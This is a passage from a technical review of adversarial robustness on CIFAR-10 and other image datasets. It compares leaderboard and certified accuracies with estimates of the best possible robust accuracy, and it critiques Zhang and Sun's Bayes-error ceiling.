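Measuring the gap between a trained network and the r-optimal classifier requires comparing a score that researchers can measure with one that they can only estimate. On CIFAR-10, the measured scores are fairly clear, but estimates of the best possible score range from 67% to 100%. The lowest estimate is for a very small radius, where robustness should be easiest.

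### Scores on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In its main CIFAR-10 ranking, an attack may change each colour value by up to 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16, in first place, so the top score had not improved in about two years. This network correctly classifies 93.7% of ordinary test images and 73.7% of attacked ones. The 2023 network that *Auto-ART* (2026) treats as the state of the art, with 70.69% accuracy under attack, is fifth in the ranking.

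Differences of a point or less between papers mean little. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tests on 2,500 images, a quarter of the test set, and leaves out one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Its scores are about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. With a sample that size, chance alone can shift a score near 70% by about a point.

*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same design and finds that robust training still substantially reduces accuracy on unperturbed images. Its ordinary reference network correctly classifies 99.44% of CIFAR-10 test images, almost 6 percentage points more than the leading robust network.

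Certified scores are lower, even at smaller radii. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) cites a certified accuracy of 62.84% at a radius of 2/255. Dai and colleagues give the best certified results they found for Euclidean distance.

| Evidence | Largest permitted change | Robust accuracy | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 8/255 per colour value | 73.7% | 2024, still first in 2026 |
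| Certificate | 2/255 per colour value | 62.84% | 2023 |
| Certificate | Euclidean distance 1 | about 40% | 2023 |
| Certificate | Euclidean distance 2 | about 20% | 2023 |

The certified rows list past records, and today's records can only be the same or higher. The best possible classifier must do at least as well as any existing one, so all four scores also indicate a lower bound on the best possible score. A certificate proves that bound for the test images, while an attack only provides evidence for it.

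### The best score on a finite dataset

If only the images in a dataset can occur, the highest possible robust accuracy depends on which images conflict, and the matching or linear program described earlier can compute it. Pydi and Jog did this for pairs of classes. For cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, the highest possible robust accuracy is still 100% at a radius of 40/255, five times the usual radius.

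The class distances that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* also imply that perfect robust accuracy is possible across all ten classes, at any radius below half the smallest distance between classes. This limit is about 27/255 for the CIFAR-10 training set and, after leaving out the few duplicate or very noisy images, about 12/255 for SVHN.

Dai and colleagues computed the lowest possible robust risk for Euclidean distance and compared it with the risk of networks trained on the same images. One of their problems has three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships) with 1,000 images each. They used TRADES, a training method from Zhang, Xing and colleagues that weights natural error and boundary error separately. At a radius where the lowest possible risk was near 0, the network's risk was still about 0.6, compared with 0.67 for random guessing.

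Both numbers are for the training images, so poor generalization can't explain the gap. The network failed to fit images that some classifier could have fitted perfectly. Dai and colleagues suggest that either the network is not flexible enough or the optimization fails, and they tried two remedies:

- Larger networks helped only at a radius of 1, the smallest they tested. At larger radii, training usually failed to converge.
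- At a radius of 3, removing the examples that even the optimal classifier gets wrong made the result worse. The risk on the full training set rose from 0.57 to 0.64.

These results suggest that the training method is responsible for the gap, but they come from unusually large radii. The common Euclidean radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. At that radius, networks fit their training images much better and lose robust accuracy mostly on new images, as Yang and colleagues and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* argue. The MNIST experiment is also a weak test of what training can achieve, because it used a small network and only 20 passes through the data.

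With all ten classes, the exact linear program is too large to solve. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 4, considering only conflicting pairs took about three minutes. Adding groups of three took almost three hours, and groups of four did not finish within a day. But the larger groups hardly matter at small radii. At a radius of 3, the CIFAR-10 training set has 3 million groups of three images whose balls share a point and 10 million groups of four, but including them did not change the computed bound. A separate upper bound on the risk of deterministic classifiers was close to the computed bound, so randomised predictions would gain little there.

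That upper bound starts to rise sharply only at a radius of about 3 for MNIST and 4.5 for CIFAR-10. The conflicts are concentrated in a few pairs of classes. The pairs that conflict most are 4 and 9 and 7 and 9 in MNIST, and birds and deer in CIFAR-10. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 image to the nearest image of another class is 8.2 for deer and 10.9 for trucks.

García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim's transport formulation is another way to compute the optimum when there are several classes. Dai and colleagues note that its numerical solver adds a smoothing term to the problem, so the answers are approximate and become exact only as this term shrinks to zero.

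### Why a sample makes the problem look easier

The lowest robust risk on a random sample is, on average, no higher than the lowest robust risk on the whole distribution. The classifier that is best for the distribution has the same average risk on a random sample as on the distribution. The classifier that is best for the sample does at least as well on that sample, because it is chosen to fit those examples.

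The average also can't fall as the sample grows. A classifier's risk on n examples is the average of its risks on the n smaller samples that each leave out one example. Its risk on each smaller sample is at least the lowest possible there, so the lowest risk on the full sample is at least the average of the lowest risks on the smaller ones.

Dai and colleagues' results for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7 show the effect. The full training set has about 6,000 images of each digit.

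| Euclidean radius | Lowest risk, 1,000 test images per digit | Lowest risk, 1,000 training images per digit | Lowest risk, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.20% | 0.45% |
| 2.5 | 1.5% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 8.8% | 11.0% |
| 3.5 | 21.8% | 22.8% | 25.9% |

Using the full training set instead of 1,000 images per digit more than doubles the lowest risk at a radius of 2. It would probably keep rising with more images, and the table can't show where it would stop. These three digits make up almost a third of the training set, so the lowest risk for all ten digits at that radius must be at least 0.1%. Dai and colleagues make a small error when they say that it is 0 at every radius where they quote a certified result, including 2 for MNIST.

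In high dimensions, the lowest robust risk on a sample can be 0 even when no classifier can reach 0 on the full distribution. In the earlier example of a cube with 3,072 coordinates whose two classes touch, the lowest robust risk is about 6% on the full distribution but almost certainly 0 on a sample of 50,000 inputs.

An optimum computed from a sample also doesn't account for random label errors. Suppose 30% of all labels are wrong at random and every image in the dataset is different. No classifier can match the labels of more than 70% of new images on average. But at a small perturbation radius, a classifier can memorise every label in the sample, so the computed optimum is 100%.

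A computed optimum of 100% therefore doesn't show that perfect robust accuracy is possible on new images. It is still a fair standard for how well a network fits its training images, which is how Dai and colleagues use it.

### Adding noise to the images

Pydi and Jog acknowledge that the optimal robust risk for the true distribution may be higher than the one they computed. To allow for images outside the dataset, they replace each image with a normal distribution centred on it. They try standard deviations up to half the mean distance between images of the two classes. With the largest standard deviation and a Euclidean radius of 3, the optimal robust risk for cats and dogs is at least 25%, compared with 0 without noise.

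They conclude that no algorithm trained with this kind of noise can have an adversarial error rate below 25% on CIFAR-10. But the bound is for classifying the noisy images, so a classifier trained on noisy images and tested on the original ones could do better.

The noise is also extreme. If two normal distributions have centres 2σ apart, the lowest robust risk at radius r is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

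1 − r/σ.

The risk is already 16% at r = 0, so noise rather than the adversary accounts for much of the 25% at r = 3. If every matched pair of images were the mean distance apart, that 25% risk would require σ to be about 9. Each colour value would then receive noise with a standard deviation about nine times the range from black to white, and no cat or dog would be recognisable.

### A ceiling based on uncertain labels

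Zhang and Sun start from the observation that an image may not be enough to determine its label. A small photograph of the back of a dog may look like a cat, and nobody can be sure which it is without knowing how the photograph was taken. They cite CIFAR-10H, in which people relabelled CIFAR-10 images and disagreed about more than a third of them. If labels are uncertain, even the Bayes optimal classifier makes mistakes, and Zhang and Sun argue that requiring robustness leads to more of them.

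They estimate how images of each class are distributed with a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of probability around every known image and adds the bumps up. They then calculate a ceiling on robust accuracy in three steps:

1. Blur the distribution by moving every input to a random point in its ball of radius r.
2. Count as failures all blurred inputs within r of a region where a different label is more probable.
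3. Among the remaining blurred inputs, count as failures those whose label is not the most probable one.

The ceiling is one minus the total probability of failure. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, it is 67.49%, and a network that Zhang and Sun trained for certified robustness reached 60.12%. For FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the ceiling is about 75% at a radius of 0.1, and their network reached 73.78%. No certified result exceeds its ceiling, which Zhang and Sun take as support for their method.

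The calculation doesn't always give a valid upper bound. If it is right for CIFAR-10, certified training on that dataset is already close to its limit, and the remaining errors come mostly from the data.

### Counting the perturbation twice

The calculation counts the adversary's change twice, once when it blurs the inputs and again when it rejects blurred inputs near another class. On the three-point line with r = 0.4, blurring spreads A evenly from −0.4 to 0.4 and B from 0.6 to 1.4. The second step then rejects A's values above 0.2 and B's below 0.8, which is a quarter of each point's blurred inputs. This gives a ceiling of 0.875, although the classifier that switches from minus to plus at 0.5 has an astuteness of 1.

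A blurred input at 0.3 is already an altered version of A. The calculation requires it to withstand a further change of up to 0.4, which could move it to 0.7. An adversary with a radius of 0.4 cannot move A that far.

The blurring step alone gives a valid upper bound on astuteness. A classifier that is right everywhere in a ball is also right at a random point in it, so its astuteness can't exceed its accuracy on the blurred data, which in turn can't exceed the Bayes accuracy of that data.

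| Radius r | Highest astuteness | Zhang and Sun's ceiling | Bayes accuracy of the blurred data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

At r = 2, a classifier that predicts plus everywhere has an astuteness of 0.8, above the supposed ceiling of 0.65. The calculation of that ceiling assumes that the best classifier changes its prediction wherever the most probable label of the blurred data changes, but this constant classifier never changes its prediction.

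Zhang and Sun justify this assumption with a theorem that optimizing for robustness means fitting the blurred distribution. This is not true in general. In the earlier example with points labelled plus, minus and plus at 0, 1 and 2 and r = 0.6, the best classifier for the blurred data predicts minus from 0.4 to 1.6. Its astuteness is 0.4, while predicting plus everywhere reaches 0.6. Both values exceed the ceiling for this example, which is 0.2.

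Zhang and Sun's experiment on Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, allows a comparison that doesn't depend on estimated densities, because the data has a known formula. At a radius of 0.15, the Bayes error of the blurred data is 9.24%, so robust accuracy can't exceed 90.76%. Their trained network has a certified accuracy of 84.24%, so this valid ceiling leaves room for up to 6.5 points of improvement. Zhang and Sun instead use a ceiling of 85.72% and conclude that there is little room for improvement.

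They also calculate a ceiling for a stricter standard, which requires the classifier to match the label of every nearby example as well as keep its prediction constant. By this standard, the CIFAR-10 network's score falls from 60.12% to 54.26%, and the Moons network's score falls from 84.24% to almost 0. When labels are random, testing more neighbours makes it more likely that one of them has the less probable label. Every classifier's score therefore tends towards 0 as the number of neighbours grows, so a low score reflects noise in the labels more than the quality of the classifier.

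### Where the ceiling for CIFAR-10 comes from

Counting the perturbation twice can't by itself explain the ceiling of 67.49%. CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are so far apart that none would conflict at 2/255 even with double counting, so the ceiling for the training images alone would be 100%.

The overlap must therefore come from the bumps in the density estimate. Wider bumps overlap more and give a lower ceiling, so the result depends on the width the researcher chooses. The 50,000 images leave almost all of the 3,072-dimensional space empty, so they provide little guidance about how much probability lies between the classes.

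The two kinds of estimate disagree mainly because the computed optimum assumes that there are no images between the known ones, while the ceiling relies on a model that may put far too many there. Existing networks provide a check on the ceiling, because no classifier should exceed it.

The leading network on RobustBench appears to exceed the 67.49% ceiling by a wide margin. AutoAttack, allowed changes of up to 8/255, failed on 7,371 of the 10,000 test images (73.7%), and the network's robust accuracy at 2/255 can't be lower than at 8/255. For the network to be within the ceiling, at least 622 of these images would need an adversarial example within 2/255 that AutoAttack missed while searching a region with four times the radius. That is possible, since surviving an attack doesn't prove that an image has no adversarial example, but it is unlikely because AutoAttack is one of the field's standard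 tests.

Zhang and Sun's estimates of ordinary Bayes error also look too high. They range from 3.1% to 5.2% for FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, so no classifier should be more than 96.9% accurate on CIFAR-10, but the reference network in *VanillaBench* is 99.44% accurate. Chance would normally account for only a few tenths of a point of that gap on 10,000 test images.

One likely explanation is that disagreement between people differs from randomness in the dataset's labels. If one person in ten calls a blurry cat a dog, but the dataset always labels such images as cats, a classifier can be right every time. Human disagreement then measures how hard the images are for people. It limits a classifier's accuracy only to the extent that the dataset's labels vary in the same way.

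These checks suggest that the best possible robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is probably above 73.7%. They don't show how far above, since even people can no longer recognize the original class in some attacked images.

### The ceiling for random changes

*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, also by Zhang and Sun, extends the calculation to classifiers that may fail on a small share of random perturbations. With perturbations of up to 2/255 and a tolerance of 10%, the best trained network scored 90.63% on CIFAR-10, within about 0.2 points of the ceiling. A majority vote over 100 random perturbations of each image raised the score to 90.77%.

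The ceiling follows from how much two balls can overlap. If a classifier predicts plus on at least 90% of one ball and minus on at least 90% of another, the two balls can share at most 20% of their volume. This limit is easy to satisfy in many dimensions. Shifting a box in 3,072 dimensions by only 0.1% of r in every coordinate reduces its overlap with the original box to 20%.

Any probabilistic robust accuracy achievable at radius r is therefore also achievable as ordinary robust accuracy at a smaller radius, here about r/1,900. For CIFAR-10, this smaller radius is about a thousandth of one brightness level. The ceiling for random changes is the earlier ceiling at a radius of practically zero, and it depends almost entirely on the estimated distribution.

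The *VanillaBench* reference network could also be used to test this ceiling. It would exceed 91% unless random changes of up to two brightness levels made its correct predictions wrong on more than 8% of the images. Such changes are tiny, so the small gap between the trained network and the ceiling is weak evidence that training has reached its limit.

### Images with a known Bayes classifier

Researchers don't need to estimate the optimum if they generate artificial images from a known distribution. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (2020), Eitan Richardson and Yair Weiss built realistic image datasets this way, so they could compute the Bayes optimal classifier and derive conditions under which no small perturbation can fool it.

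Those conditions don't always hold. Suppose two equally common classes differ only in one coordinate, which has mean 0 for both but a standard deviation of 0.01 for the minus class and 1 for the plus class. The Bayes optimal classifier predicts minus within about 0.03 of zero and is right 98.7% of the time. But an adversary who can change the coordinate by 0.07 can push every minus example out of that band. This fragility comes from the distribution, and any classifier with the same accuracy would share it.

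In Richardson and Weiss's experiments, convolutional networks learned vulnerable classifiers even on datasets where the Bayes optimal classifier was robust. Support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, which predict from a weighted sum of similarities to training examples, learned robust classifiers from the same data.

This is the clearest evidence that the data distribution need not be the cause of the vulnerability. A robust classifier with the highest possible accuracy existed, and another method produced a robust classifier from the same number of training examples. The vulnerability must therefore have come from the networks or the way they were trained. The result applies to photographs only if they resemble the artificial images in the relevant ways, although Richardson and Weiss report the same pattern on real images.

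### Adversarial training and the nearest neighbour

Researchers can make a similar comparison on real datasets without knowing the optimum, by testing whether a much simpler method is more robust than adversarial training. Amir Hagai and Yair Weiss did this in *On Adversarial Training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (2024), using 135 two-class problems, one for each pair of classes within CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On average, the nearest neighbour classifier had higher accuracy under attack than networks trained with TRADES.

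In tests on perturbations slightly different from those used in training, the nearest neighbour classifier was more robust than almost all of 69 robust networks from the leaderboard. Adversarial training seems to protect networks mainly against the particular perturbations they were trained on, whereas a nearest neighbour classifier is robust at its training images to any perturbation that is small compared with the distance between classes.

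The two-class results show that TRADES falls short of what is possible with the same training images, so neither the distribution nor the sample size can explain the whole gap on those problems. Nearest neighbours would still be a poor replacement for the leading networks. On all ten CIFAR-10 classes, a classifier that compares images pixel by pixel gets well under half of the test images right, so its robust accuracy at the usual radius is far below the best network's 73.7%.
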